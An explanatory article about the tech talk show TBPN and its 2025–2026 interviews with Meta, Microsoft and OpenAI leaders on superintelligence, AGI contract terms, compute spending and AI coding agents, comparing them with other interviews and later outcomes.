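# TBPN's interviews with AI lab leaders and big tech executives

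## What TBPN is and how its interviews work

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, is an American talk show about technology companies and the people who run and fund them. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former startup founders, present it live from Los Angeles for about three hours each weekday. It streams on X and YouTube and is later released as a podcast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI have come on to talk about artificial intelligence, as have many of their employees. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought the show on April 2, 2026. Its head of applications, Fidji Simo, announced the purchase in *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026).

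### Two founders and a podcast

Coogan co-founded Soylent, a maker of meal-replacement drinks, in 2013, and a few years later Lucy, which sells nicotine gum and pouches. Lucy helped him become an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, according to the Vanity Fair profile *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?* (Black, 2026). Hays came from advertising. He founded Branded Native, a YouTube advertising business, and then, with his wife Sarah Chase Hays, a financial technology startup called Party Round, which later became Capital. Both men were rich before the show began, from selling companies and investing early in others. Coogan also had some on-camera experience from his documentary-style YouTube channel, which has nearly half a million subscribers, according to Talking Biz News.

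The two met in 2023 through a friend who ran a health care startup, and their first business ideas included an energy drink for office workers. In October 2024, they launched a weekly podcast named Technology Brothers. Hays chose the name because "tech bro" had become an insult and he wanted to reclaim it. In an early video, they printed out a post by a popular anonymous X account and analyzed it on camera. The account's owner shared the video with 100,000 followers, so they did the same with another account. Coogan described this to Black as "our first growth hack".

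Dylan Abruscato, the show's president, gave the rest of the chronology in Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026). The hosts recorded the first episodes in a dark room at the Jonathan Club in downtown Los Angeles. They went from one episode a week to three, then five, then began broadcasting all five live, and added guests only after that. Abruscato said AI news moved so fast that a recorded episode felt stale by the time it was posted. The show took its present name in March 2025, and Abruscato believes the daily three-hour broadcasts from a Hollywood studio started the same month.

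The show became known through its coverage of AI hiring in the summer of 2025, when Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were bidding for researchers with offers that Abruscato puts at $100 million. Coogan and Hays reported each move the way a sports channel reports a player changing teams, with breaking-news alerts and trading cards for social media.

### A day on air

Fast Company's *TBPN* (2026) reports that the hosts start planning each show from what is trending on the social network X, whereas producers at the business channel CNBC look at the public markets in the morning. Hays told the magazine that they cover about 50 to 100 topics a day. Coogan writes a newsletter on the day's news before the broadcast, and the team ranks the stories by how much they matter to the audience.

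The stream starts at 11 a.m. Pacific time. For roughly the first hour, the hosts discuss the news with each other and read out posts. Between noon and one, they usually bring on one or two well-known chief executives, whom Abruscato calls "Tier 1" guests. He likens the third hour, when young founders appear briefly, to a lightning round. Many of them come to announce that they have raised money. On big occasions, one company's staff may fill much of the schedule instead.

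Each guest gets a segment in a longer program, and the next guest is usually waiting. The podcast listing that Coogan and Hays publish for *TBPN* gives the start time of every segment, which shows how long each one ran. On one day in February 2026, seven guests appeared in a row, including the chief executive of the ride-hailing company Lyft and a neurosurgeon who grows neurons on electrodes. Their segments ran from about eight to forty minutes. Booking a famous guest can take long negotiation, but Abruscato said that booking others takes a direct message and a link to a video call.

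The hosts read the sponsors' messages themselves, often in the middle of a thought. On August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released its model GPT-5, one host joked that Altman's supercars get him to the office faster and save him time and money. The next sentence in TBPN's transcript is a pitch to viewers to save time and money with Ramp, which sells corporate cards and accounting software. The hosts also strike a gong when a guest announces a funding round. They have gone through several sizes of gong, and Black watched them consider an 80-inch one priced at $40,000. According to TBPN's highlights of the Nadella interview, they struck the gong at the end of his visit for Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI.

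The show takes most of its style from sports commentary. The GPT-5 broadcast opened at a whiteboard, with OpenAI's executives on offense. The defense was made up of rival models, fans of Elon Musk, and the "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The show can treat AI risk lightly, as when viewers heard that the doomers "have had a terrible season". The opening also included bad news for OpenAI. A colleague of the hosts reported that GPT-5 had scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 16% for Grok 4, the model from Musk's company xAI.

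Neither host claims to be a reporter. Abruscato, the show's president, told Television Academy that publicists offer TBPN exclusive news many times a day. The team sends them to the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, whose journalists will "ask those hard-hitting questions", and then offers them a slot on the show to discuss the news. By his account, the show leaves the testing of claims largely to others, which matters to anyone using these interviews as evidence.

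### A small audience that advertisers want

TBPN's audience is small by television standards. The Next Web (2026) reported an average of about 70,000 viewers per episode in April 2026, and UnHerd gave the same figure a month later. Abruscato repeated it in June as a count of unique viewers across all platforms, so at least that version of the figure comes from the company. Coogan told UnHerd that his target audience is around 200,000 people, mostly founders and executives, and that adding topics to reach ten million views would lose them. Hays has said that some fans, such as the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, are more valuable to the show as viewers than as guests.

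Until the sale, the show made its money from advertising and had no outside investors. Hays sold sponsorships by the year and promised each sponsor that no competitor in its category could sponsor the show. He pitched the arrangement as similar to a Formula One team's, according to Net Influencer's *Creator-Led Tech Show 'TBPN' Nearly Sells Out 2026 Ad Inventory*. The show's notes listed 16 sponsors in August 2025 and 29 by February 2026, among them Google's Gemini, the New York Stock Exchange and Cognition, a startup that sells an AI software engineer.

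The revenue figures in circulation come from The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) cites it for $5 million in expected advertising revenue in 2025 and a plan to triple that in 2026. The Next Web, citing the same newspaper, reports that the show was on course for more than $30 million in 2026. If the higher figure is right, and if roughly the same 70,000 people tune in each day, sponsors were paying over $400 a year for each of them. That is more than sponsors pay for an ordinary podcast listener, and they were paying it to reach people who choose software for companies and decide where venture capital goes.

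Some sponsors' executives were also guests. Scott Wu, who runs Cognition, appeared the day GPT-5 launched, and Cognition was on the sponsor list by mid-September. The president of Shopify and the chief executive of Okta each had a segment in February 2026 while their companies were advertising. During Nadella's interview, a host relayed a question from the head of Ramp, "who makes the show possible", about how to manage a workforce when AI tools may improve quickly.

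Axios, citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI would wind down TBPN's advertising business after the purchase. Five months later, the business had shrunk but was still running. TBPN's notes for an episode in early September 2026 list ten sponsors. On the same episode, Coogan read a message for Codex, OpenAI's own product for coding and other work.

### Why executives come

Chief executives on TBPN don't have to explain industry terms. Coogan told Black that other shows would describe Amazon Web Services as Amazon's cloud computing business, but "we just say AWS." The hosts have raised money and sold companies themselves, and they know many of their guests socially. On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years.

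The hosts openly like the industry. They started the show partly to counter what they saw as the negativity of technology journalists, who in Hays's view can mean well and still "miss the true story". This matched the mood among founders. In 2024 the publicist Lulu Cheng Meservey, who later advised Coogan and Hays on their launch, published *Go Direct*, a manifesto warning founders against handing control of their story to the media. According to UnHerd, the technology world is more suspicious of journalists than ever, and guests know the hosts will not grill them aggressively. For the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's executives gave TBPN the sort of exclusive interviews that, Black remarks, technology reporters had spent years begging for.

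By late 2025 the hosts were pushing back on the complaint that they cheered for everything. Hays said they felt responsible for calling out big companies, including those whose leaders come on the show. They had begun to talk more about jobs lost to AI and psychosis linked to chatbots. Hays was aiming for a position of "Technology is good, but we can still have real concerns around humanity." He also called TBPN the "Switzerland of technology" because it often puts competitors on the same episode.

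### The AI guests and their vocabulary

Five terms come up again and again in the interviews with AI companies.

- A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab.
- AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ and people in the field dispute them.
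- Superintelligence means AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
- Compute is the chips, data centers and power that companies use to train and run AI models.
- An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing and testing software.

Most of the important AI interviews took place on a handful of days. The show's newsletter for August 7, *We're Interviewing OpenAI Leadership All Day* (2025), announced the first. For the second, the hosts set up at Meta's headquarters during Meta Connect, the company's annual product event; TBPN's *Meta Connect Recap, 𝕏 Timeline Reactions* (2025) followed a day later. Altman came on in October with the head of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, according to the notes to TBPN's *Sam Altman LIVE on Sora, Hollywood, & the Future of Ads* (2025). TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes the broadcasts, lists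 Nadella and three colleagues from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as guests on October 28, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership. Altman returned in February 2026, and TBPN (2026) released that conversation as a separate episode.

| Guest | Post at the time | Episode date | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer, OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 |
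| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer, OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer, OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 |
| Max Schwarzer | Researcher, OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 |
| Scott Wu | Co-founder and chief executive, Cognition | August 7, 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 |
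| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | September 17, 2025 | Meta Connect |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, Meta | September 17, 2025 | Meta Connect |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | September 17, 2025 | Meta Connect |
| Sam Altman, with Bill Peebles | Chief executive, OpenAI; head of Sora | October 10, 2025 | Sora |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | October 28, 2025 | New Microsoft–OpenAI terms |
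| Jay Parikh | Executive vice president, Core AI, Microsoft | October 28, 2025 | New Microsoft–OpenAI terms |
| Kyle Daigle | Chief operating officer, GitHub (part of Microsoft) | October 28, 2025 | New Microsoft–OpenAI terms |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic's Super Bowl ads; Codex |

Nearly all of these people came with something to launch, announce or answer. As of June 2026, the hosts were still waiting to interview the chief executives of Google, Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and Tesla.

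Interview lengths varied a lot. Altman's second interview ran 37 minutes. On GPT-5 day, going by the start times, Chen and Brockman had a little over half an hour each and Friar had about twenty minutes. Interviews at Meta Connect were shorter, with 13 guests in under two hours. By TBPN's timings from that day, Wang, who was running Meta's effort to build superintelligence, had about seven and a half minutes. The film director James Cameron, there to discuss virtual reality, had slightly longer. Zuckerberg had just under twelve minutes to cover both smart glasses and AI.

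## Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang on superintelligence, September 2025

The broadcast from Meta Connect lasted three hours and twelve minutes, and Coogan called it "our biggest live show ever". Nine of the thirteen guests worked for Meta. The company had just announced the Meta Ray-Ban Display, glasses with a small screen in the lens, and the Neural Band, a wristband that detects muscle signals so the wearer can control the glasses with finger movements. Coogan and Hays had already tried Meta's glasses at three demonstrations and were plainly impressed. They asked little about superintelligence, partly because the event was a hardware launch, even though two of their guests led Meta's attempt to build it.

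### Zuckerberg's twelve minutes

Coogan first asked what developers might build for such a small display. Zuckerberg said Meta would start with partners' apps and hoped to open the glasses up later. He thought the wristband might become its own platform, used for instance to control a television.

Hays then asked about the team's foresight in bringing glasses and AI together. Zuckerberg gave three reasons for thinking glasses will be the next major computing device. They let people stay present with each other, while a phone distracts them. They let an AI see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, and talk to them all day. And only glasses can blend realistic holograms into the physical world. He added that he had started Meta's AI research group and the forerunner of its hardware division, both around 2014.

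Coogan asked the only direct question about superintelligence, which was what "personal superintelligence" means in the longer term. Meta uses the term for its goal of giving each person a highly capable AI that knows the context of their life. As an example, Coogan asked whether he could photograph Zuckerberg's watch and have the AI order one for his business partner. Zuckerberg described a broader use. The wearer now calls up the assistant with a phrase or a gesture, but he envisioned it running all the time, unless turned off, and following the wearer's conversations. When a fact seems likely to help, the assistant would find it and show it in the corner of the wearer's vision. It could also go away to work on something and come back after the conversation. Zuckerberg said he often noticed during conversations that he was missing information he wanted.

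That would be a useful product, but nothing in the description requires superintelligence. Neither host asked how it differed from a good assistant.

The hosts didn't ask about privacy either. An assistant that follows its owner's conversations also listens to everyone the owner talks to. Earlier in the same broadcast, the hosts had discussed a startup whose livestreaming device let wearers turn off the light that shows they are recording, and Coogan said people seemed to want the light. A year later, when cinemas and schools were banning smart glasses, the technology journalist Alex Heath pressed Zuckerberg about privacy. Zuckerberg defended Meta's recording light but admitted that the company had "let up" on explaining its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

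Coogan, who has bought advertising on Meta's platforms, asked what happens to brands when every customer has a superintelligence. Zuckerberg expects brands to matter more. He said that economic theory assumes buyers have perfect information, and that AI will bring the world closer to that, as the internet did. In his view, once everyone knows everything about a product, the deciding factor is whether they trust the company behind it.

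Meta depends on advertising, and an assistant that favored advertisers wouldn't give its user perfect information. Zuckerberg came closer to addressing this problem in September 2026, in an interview that Heath summarized in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. He said Meta would eventually take a small cut of the transactions its AI agent makes, and the businesses selling to users might pay it. That leaves open whether the agent would steer users toward those businesses.

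The last question was about James Cameron's work with Meta on virtual reality and how many pairs of glasses people will own. Zuckerberg compared augmented-reality glasses to phones, and headsets to televisions. Glasses have little room for a battery and processor, so he expects the most immersive experiences to stay on headsets, much as the most demanding video games stay on consoles and PCs.

Then Hays announced that it was time for the gong. Zuckerberg struck it in honor of Meta Connect and signed it, and the hosts said they would retire it to a museum of technology business they were building.

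Nobody asked what all this would cost, why Meta had rebuilt its AI lab that summer, or whether superintelligence might be dangerous. The first two topics were in the news, and *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports details a host could have raised. Meta had invested a reported $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the startup Wang ran, and then made him chief AI officer. In August it reportedly froze hiring in its AI division while it split the staff into four teams. One researcher on the core team had returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

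### Wang's pitch

Wang had appeared about half an hour before Zuckerberg. Coogan asked him for the pitch he would use to hire a star AI scientist. Wang replied that Meta had everything it needed to achieve superintelligence and said, "There are no obstacles." He said Meta's business could support "literally hundreds of billions of dollars of compute", and its products could bring superintelligence to everyone on the planet. He put the team at about 100 people and said other labs were ten times larger. His rule was to hire only people who were among the very best few at another lab.

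These are the most quotable claims of the night, and they are best read as the recruiting pitch Coogan had asked for. Recruiting pitches leave out the obstacles, so it was up to the hosts to ask about them afterwards. They could have drawn on their discussion before the guests arrived, about reports that China was telling its technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia AI chip. Coogan reasoned that a government expecting the decisive breakthrough that year would buy every chip it could and worry about domestic manufacturing later. That is some evidence that Beijing, at least, didn't think superintelligence was imminent. Wang gave no date for superintelligence, and the hosts didn't ask him for one.

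Safety came up once, when Coogan asked how Wang was thinking about the pillars of the organization, naming them as "research, safety, product". Hays added a remark about Meta's enormous reach before Wang could reply. Wang said the team had three parts, infrastructure, research and product, and described each without mentioning safety. Hays then asked about the advantage of having an experienced hardware team.

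One live answer is weak evidence about a whole company, so the omission doesn't mean that Meta was ignoring safety. But a two-word follow-up would have settled whether anyone on the team was responsible for safety. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company tested that model for the most severe risks under its own safety framework, found that it met the framework's thresholds for release, and gave it additional safety training.

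Much of the remaining conversation was about products. Wang called glasses the "natural delivery mechanism" for superintelligence and predicted that having superintelligence so close to the eyes and ears would feel like gaining 100 IQ points. Hays suggested that chatbots wouldn't be the most important AI product in ten years. Wang agreed that there had been little product innovation since ChatGPT, except in coding.

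Coogan's best question, near the end, was whether the common prediction that AI would write 90% of code meant ten times as much code or the same amount from a tenth of the staff. Wang didn't choose, but said AI coding had "radicalized" him and forecast that within five years an AI model would be able to produce all the code he had ever written. Coogan moved on to advice for young people, and Wang told 13-year-olds to spend all their time "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI.

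### What Zuckerberg told Alex Heath that week

Heath had interviewed Zuckerberg at greater length at Meta's headquarters the week before Connect, for the first episode of Access, a podcast that Heath hosts with Ellis Hamburger. The interview, Zuckerberg and Heath's *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025), came out on September 18, the day after the TBPN broadcast. It also began with the glasses, but its second half was about Meta's AI strategy.

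Heath published the main answers in his newsletter, Sources, in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. Zuckerberg said he had started a new lab because Meta hadn't been on the trajectory it needed to reach the frontier. He described the core team as a "group science project", small enough for each member to hold the whole thing in their head. He wanted few managers, because technical skills decay quickly in management, and he set no deadlines, because the researchers already put pressure on themselves. He also believed Meta had more compute per researcher than any other lab.

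Zuckerberg said it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. He pointed to railroads and the fiber-optic cables of the dot-com years. Both eventually proved valuable, but companies took on too much debt building them, and many failed when demand was slow to arrive. AI might be an exception if models and demand both kept growing. Molla quotes him in *Zuckerberg* as saying that, for Meta, "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was higher on the other side. He had pledged $600 billion for American data centers and infrastructure through 2028.

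Heath also asked about Zuckerberg's claim, in his July essay on personal superintelligence, that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves. Zuckerberg said a team had built an agent from Llama 4, Meta's model at the time, and it had made changes to Facebook's algorithm of the kind that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion. He said such changes were still a low percentage of all improvements. This is probably the most useful thing he said that week for judging how far along Meta was, because it describes something an AI had done.

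The same interview covered his relations with the Trump administration (Smith, 2025) and how many display glasses Meta had made. heise online's *Mark Zuckerberg considers "bursting of the AI bubble" possible* reports that Meta had made a few hundred thousand, priced at $800 a pair. That figure would have been useful on TBPN, where the discussion was about glasses replacing phones.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Coogan and Hays. Heath had a recorded sit-down, while they had twelve minutes outdoors during a product launch, with a crowd watching. But Zuckerberg was discussing these subjects openly that week, and he used the same "group science project" line on Rowan Cheung's podcast. Coogan and Hays had time to ask about the lab, and he would very likely have answered on TBPN too.

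### What Meta has built since

Wang's claim about money has held up. Meta's capital spending was $72.22 billion in 2025, and its finance chief forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, according to DIGIT. The two years total roughly $190 billion to $205 billion, though not all of it is for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending was nearly double that of a year earlier. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the spending was squeezing profit and free cash flow even as revenue grew quickly.

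The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, did not arrive until April 2026. Meta did not release its weights, the trained parameters that others would need to run the model themselves. A Meta executive conceded that it wasn't a new state of the art and that it trailed in coding, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a July update still lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding measure. In August, Zuckerberg said in Heath's *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026) that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models".

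Those turned out to be Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, released on October 12, 2026. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Outside testing supports this. Artificial Analysis placed Wonder Full in the top three on several tests of agents and professional work, according to 爱范儿's *小扎发布神秘西瓜模型，跑分媲美Opus 5.5，口碑却一言难尽* (2026). The Chinese report's headline also describes a mixed reception.

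Meta got back to the frontier about thirteen months after Wang said nothing stood in its way. It is harder to say whether a team of 100 did it. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits "teams across Meta" and a data center drawing about a gigawatt. It also calls the models "another step toward" personal superintelligence, so by Meta's own account, the company has not yet reached the goal Wang was recruiting for.

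Zuckerberg has become more forthcoming about what went wrong before. In his September 2026 interview with Heath, he said he had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would be like Meta's other machine learning work, and that Llama 4 was "off the trajectory". Llama 4 came out before Wang joined, so this doesn't contradict Wang's pitch. TBPN might have got a similar answer by asking about the rebuilding, especially as Zuckerberg had given Heath the short version a year earlier.

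Meta's approach to openness has ended up mixed. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under a license that lets anyone use and modify it (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, with some commercial limits. It hasn't said whether it will release the weights of the Wonder models. Zuckerberg told Heath that some of Meta's work is open and some closed, and criticized unnamed labs for training more advanced models and not releasing them at all.

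The product closest to what Zuckerberg described on TBPN is an agent, also named Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026. It has its own virtual computer and works on its owner's goals around the clock. Zuckerberg's own agent plans a weekly baking project with his daughter, orders the ingredients and critiques videos of his martial arts training. Muse does the "go off and do work for you" part of his 2025 answer, but it runs in the cloud and gets its context mainly from the owner's email and accounts. Zuckerberg says Meta won't be able to see what users keep on the virtual computer. The Next Web noted that when he made that promise, Meta hadn't yet published the details outsiders would need to check it.

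### More code, and somewhat more product

Wang's coding forecast runs until September 2030, but it already looks cautious because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Coogan asked whether this would mean more code or fewer programmers, which has turned out to be the more interesting question. Meta has tried both producing more code and employing fewer programmers.

In January 2026, Meta executives began planning a reorganization called Project OT, in which AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. They modeled cuts of up to 60% in some teams. In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. The evening before the layoffs, Zuckerberg canceled a second round planned for November. Reuters revealed Project OT in August, and SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) retells the Reuters investigation.

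Meta's internal figures suggest why replacing people was harder than producing code. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, sets out four of them, each compared with a year earlier:

| Measure at Meta | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
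| Time employees spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

The first two come from an internal post by Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, who had appeared on TBPN after Wang. Code changes more than tripled, while the features users received grew by about a third. The number of new features per code change seems to have fallen by more than half, though this is a rough estimate because the two measures cover different things. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, as infrastructure work often does. Meanwhile, employees were spending far more time on repairs, and Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes a company left with low morale.

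## Microsoft and OpenAI executives on AGI, coding agents and compute

At Meta, AI was producing code faster than employees could make it dependable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had described the same problem on TBPN on October 28, 2025, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership. He thought AI had become brilliant at some things but was still unreliable at others, and he expected the gaps to close slowly. Coogan and Hays spoke with him for about half an hour during their broadcast from GitHub Universe, the annual conference of Microsoft's code-hosting company, in San Francisco.

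### A contract that depends on AGI

OpenAI was converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27% of it, worth $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

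OpenAI could no longer settle the arrival of AGI by announcing it, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Hays read out the terms on TBPN before Nadella arrived, and two of the most valuable ones depended on the panel:

| Term | How long it was to last |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI |
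| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI |

Under these terms, Microsoft was better off the longer the panel took to find that AGI had arrived. This gave Nadella a reason to be hard to convince, though it doesn't mean he was wrong about AGI.

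Hays asked how the panel would decide when experts define AGI differently. Nadella joked that he would put the hosts on it. He said AGI had become "a bit of a nonsensical word" and that he thought Altman agreed. Neither host pointed out that Microsoft's new contract depended on that word, since payments would continue until someone certified AGI. They also didn't ask who would appoint the panel, what standard it would apply, or what the "appropriate safety guardrails" promised in the terms for models built after AGI were.

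Before the interview, Hays had predicted that the companies would have to renegotiate many of the terms "again and again down the road". About six months later, in May, The Information's *OpenAI to Save $97B in Microsoft Deal* (2026) covered a renegotiated agreement.

### The billion dollars that Gates expected to lose

Coogan pointed out that Microsoft makes about $1 billion in revenue every business day, and asked how big a decision its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI had been in 2019.

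Microsoft became OpenAI's first cloud provider in 2016, after Elon Musk emailed Nadella to ask for Azure credits. OpenAI was then using reinforcement learning to train AI to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI later moved to other clouds, and Nadella lost touch. In 2019 Altman came to him convinced that language models would keep improving as they got bigger. Microsoft, which makes office software, had long wanted computers to handle ordinary language, and Nadella doubted he would have committed fully to anything else.

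The board had to approve the investment. Nadella said it wasn't hard to persuade people, although OpenAI was a nonprofit and Bill Gates told him he would burn the billion dollars. Nadella also said nobody at Microsoft expected a hundredfold return. The stake announced that day was worth 135 times the first billion, but only about ten times the $13.5 billion Microsoft eventually committed.

Nadella said that the whole $13.5 billion was "fully committed" before ChatGPT "became a thing". TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), an automated summary, instead describes the money as "fully deployed" before ChatGPT, but a company can pay out a commitment over years. Even Nadella's version is questionable, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023. He is right only if the companies had already agreed on that investment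 privately, or if he was thinking of ChatGPT's later success.

Nadella traced the increase in Microsoft's investment from $1 billion to $10 billion back to 2021, when he first saw GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, later told the hosts that his team had first used OpenAI's model to write documentation, because programmers hate writing it, and then found that the model could write the code too. Hays repeatedly brought up Nadella's foresight. The first $1 billion did require some foresight, but Nadella had seen a working product by the time Microsoft committed most of the money.

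### Spiky intelligence and the nines

Nadella explained why he thought AGI was some way off, though he didn't define it. He said today's models have "jagged" or "spiky" intelligence, exceptional at some tasks and poor at others. He borrowed Andrej Karpathy's point that even exponential improvement in one ability doesn't remove the weak spots elsewhere. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI. Those weak spots have to become reliable one nine at a time, from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, and progress on each nine may be linear or slower.

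The nines matter for agents because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an error in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% about 99%. Real agents do better because they can notice and fix their mistakes, but a model that looks almost perfect on short questions can still fail at most long jobs.

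Nadella gave the example of a spreadsheet. A good Excel model has clear assumptions and formulas, and its owner can keep changing it, but one that an AI produces in a single attempt may look finished and be impossible to revise. Microsoft responded with an agent that writes ordinary Excel formulas, which the user can adjust. Nadella made a similar complaint about AI coding, saying that people generate code until they lose control of the project.

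He said the conventional view is that intelligence rises with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. But he said a single researcher might find a method that changes this ("Who the heck knows, man?"), and he wasn't predicting that research would slow down.

A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have to get long chains of steps right to do this, so reliability in coding has improved faster than Nadella's talk of linear progress would suggest, though he did name coding as a field where it would improve early. Meta's 40% rise in major incidents also supports his distinction between producing work and being able to trust it. Progress seemed uneven inside GitHub too, where Daigle said AI was incredibly helpful in software but hadn't yet proved as valuable in IT and business operations.

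### Rival agents on one platform

GitHub's main announcement at the conference was Agent HQ, which lets a developer give the same project to Codex from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI. Each agent works in its own branch, a separate line of changes, and the developer compares the results before accepting any. Nadella described this as normal for Microsoft, since Azure already runs Linux and databases that compete with Microsoft's own. He said Google was welcome to put Gemini on Azure too.

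It also lets Microsoft profit whichever lab is ahead. Coogan asked whether Microsoft would leave some things to OpenAI or compete with it on everything. Nadella wanted to use OpenAI's models while Mustafa Suleyman's team built Microsoft's own for speech, images and text.

Before Nadella arrived, Hays said that OpenAI and Microsoft Office were on a "collision course", because people already use ChatGPT for much of what they could do in Microsoft's products. The hosts didn't ask Nadella about this, and it has turned out to be the harder question for Microsoft. Jared Palmer, a former head of AI at the web-development company Vercel, was 13 days into a senior job at GitHub. He forecast on the same broadcast that within a year or so the labs would take their coding agents "vertical by vertical" into banking, health care and consulting.

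Palmer's forecast already looked accurate by February 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told TBPN that Claude had become quite capable in Excel and now worked in PowerPoint, and that Anthropic wanted its models to be as good at other office work as they are at coding. Altman said much the same about Codex that day, so both labs, which Microsoft welcomes onto its platform, were building for the customers of Microsoft's best-known products.

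### Efficiency and return

Nadella measured efficiency in "tokens per dollar per watt". A token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes as a unit, so the measure shows how much output a data center gets for its money and electricity. Better chips raise it, and so do cheaper buildings and cooling. Nadella said he now knew more about cooling systems than he had ever expected to. He planned to lease more data centers because he expected competition among the many builders to bring prices down. The measure is useful for running a data center, but it counts all tokens equally, even when a model uses ten times as many to reach the same answer.

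Hays asked whether Nadella cared more about return on investment than rivals who said they only cared about winning. Nadella replied that people can think that way while someone else keeps handing them billions, "but at some point, that party ends". He added that short-term thinking doesn't help in a platform shift either. Both points are sensible, but they commit Microsoft to very little. Asking what return he expected, and by when, would have helped.

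He said that technology makes up 4% or 5% of GDP and that AI should raise its share to 10% or 15% in the long term. He explained this by saying that the rest of the economy would grow faster, but technology's share can only rise if technology grows faster than everything else. He may have meant that AI would speed up growth everywhere, which is a different prediction.

The hosts discussed Xbox with Nadella for several minutes and did not ask whether AI might be dangerous. At the end of the interview, he struck the gong to mark the 27% stake, then signed the gong.

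### What the Patels asked

In November, Nadella gave a much longer interview, lasting more than 75 minutes, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. It opened with Fairwater 2, a Microsoft data center, and had chapters on how companies will make money from AGI, whose profit margins will grow most, Microsoft's own chips, its capital spending and whether other countries will trust American AI companies. The Dwarkesh Podcast's episode summary also lists a move from charging per user to charging per agent, and Microsoft's exclusive rights to some kinds of access to OpenAI's models.

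These questions are about how Microsoft makes money and what could go wrong, and one answer helps explain what Nadella had told TBPN. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025) quotes him explaining why Microsoft won't design its data centers around one model. He said a single breakthrough in how labs build models could make the whole network layout obsolete, which he called "a scary thing". Supporting every model had sounded like company culture on TBPN, but he described it to the Patels as a way to protect an enormous capital investment.

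Coogan and Hays covered people and history better than the Patels did. The Patels' interview has no chapter on the 2019 investment, while TBPN covered Musk's email and Gates's warning in a few minutes. The Patels' interview also has no chapter on the dangers of AI.

### Sixty hours of Codex

Alexander Embiricos, who leads product for Codex at OpenAI, followed Nadella on the October broadcast. He said his team had recently run Codex for more than sixty hours on one "incredibly hard task". The run needed more text than the model can process at once, so the model and the software around it had to manage which text to keep in its context.

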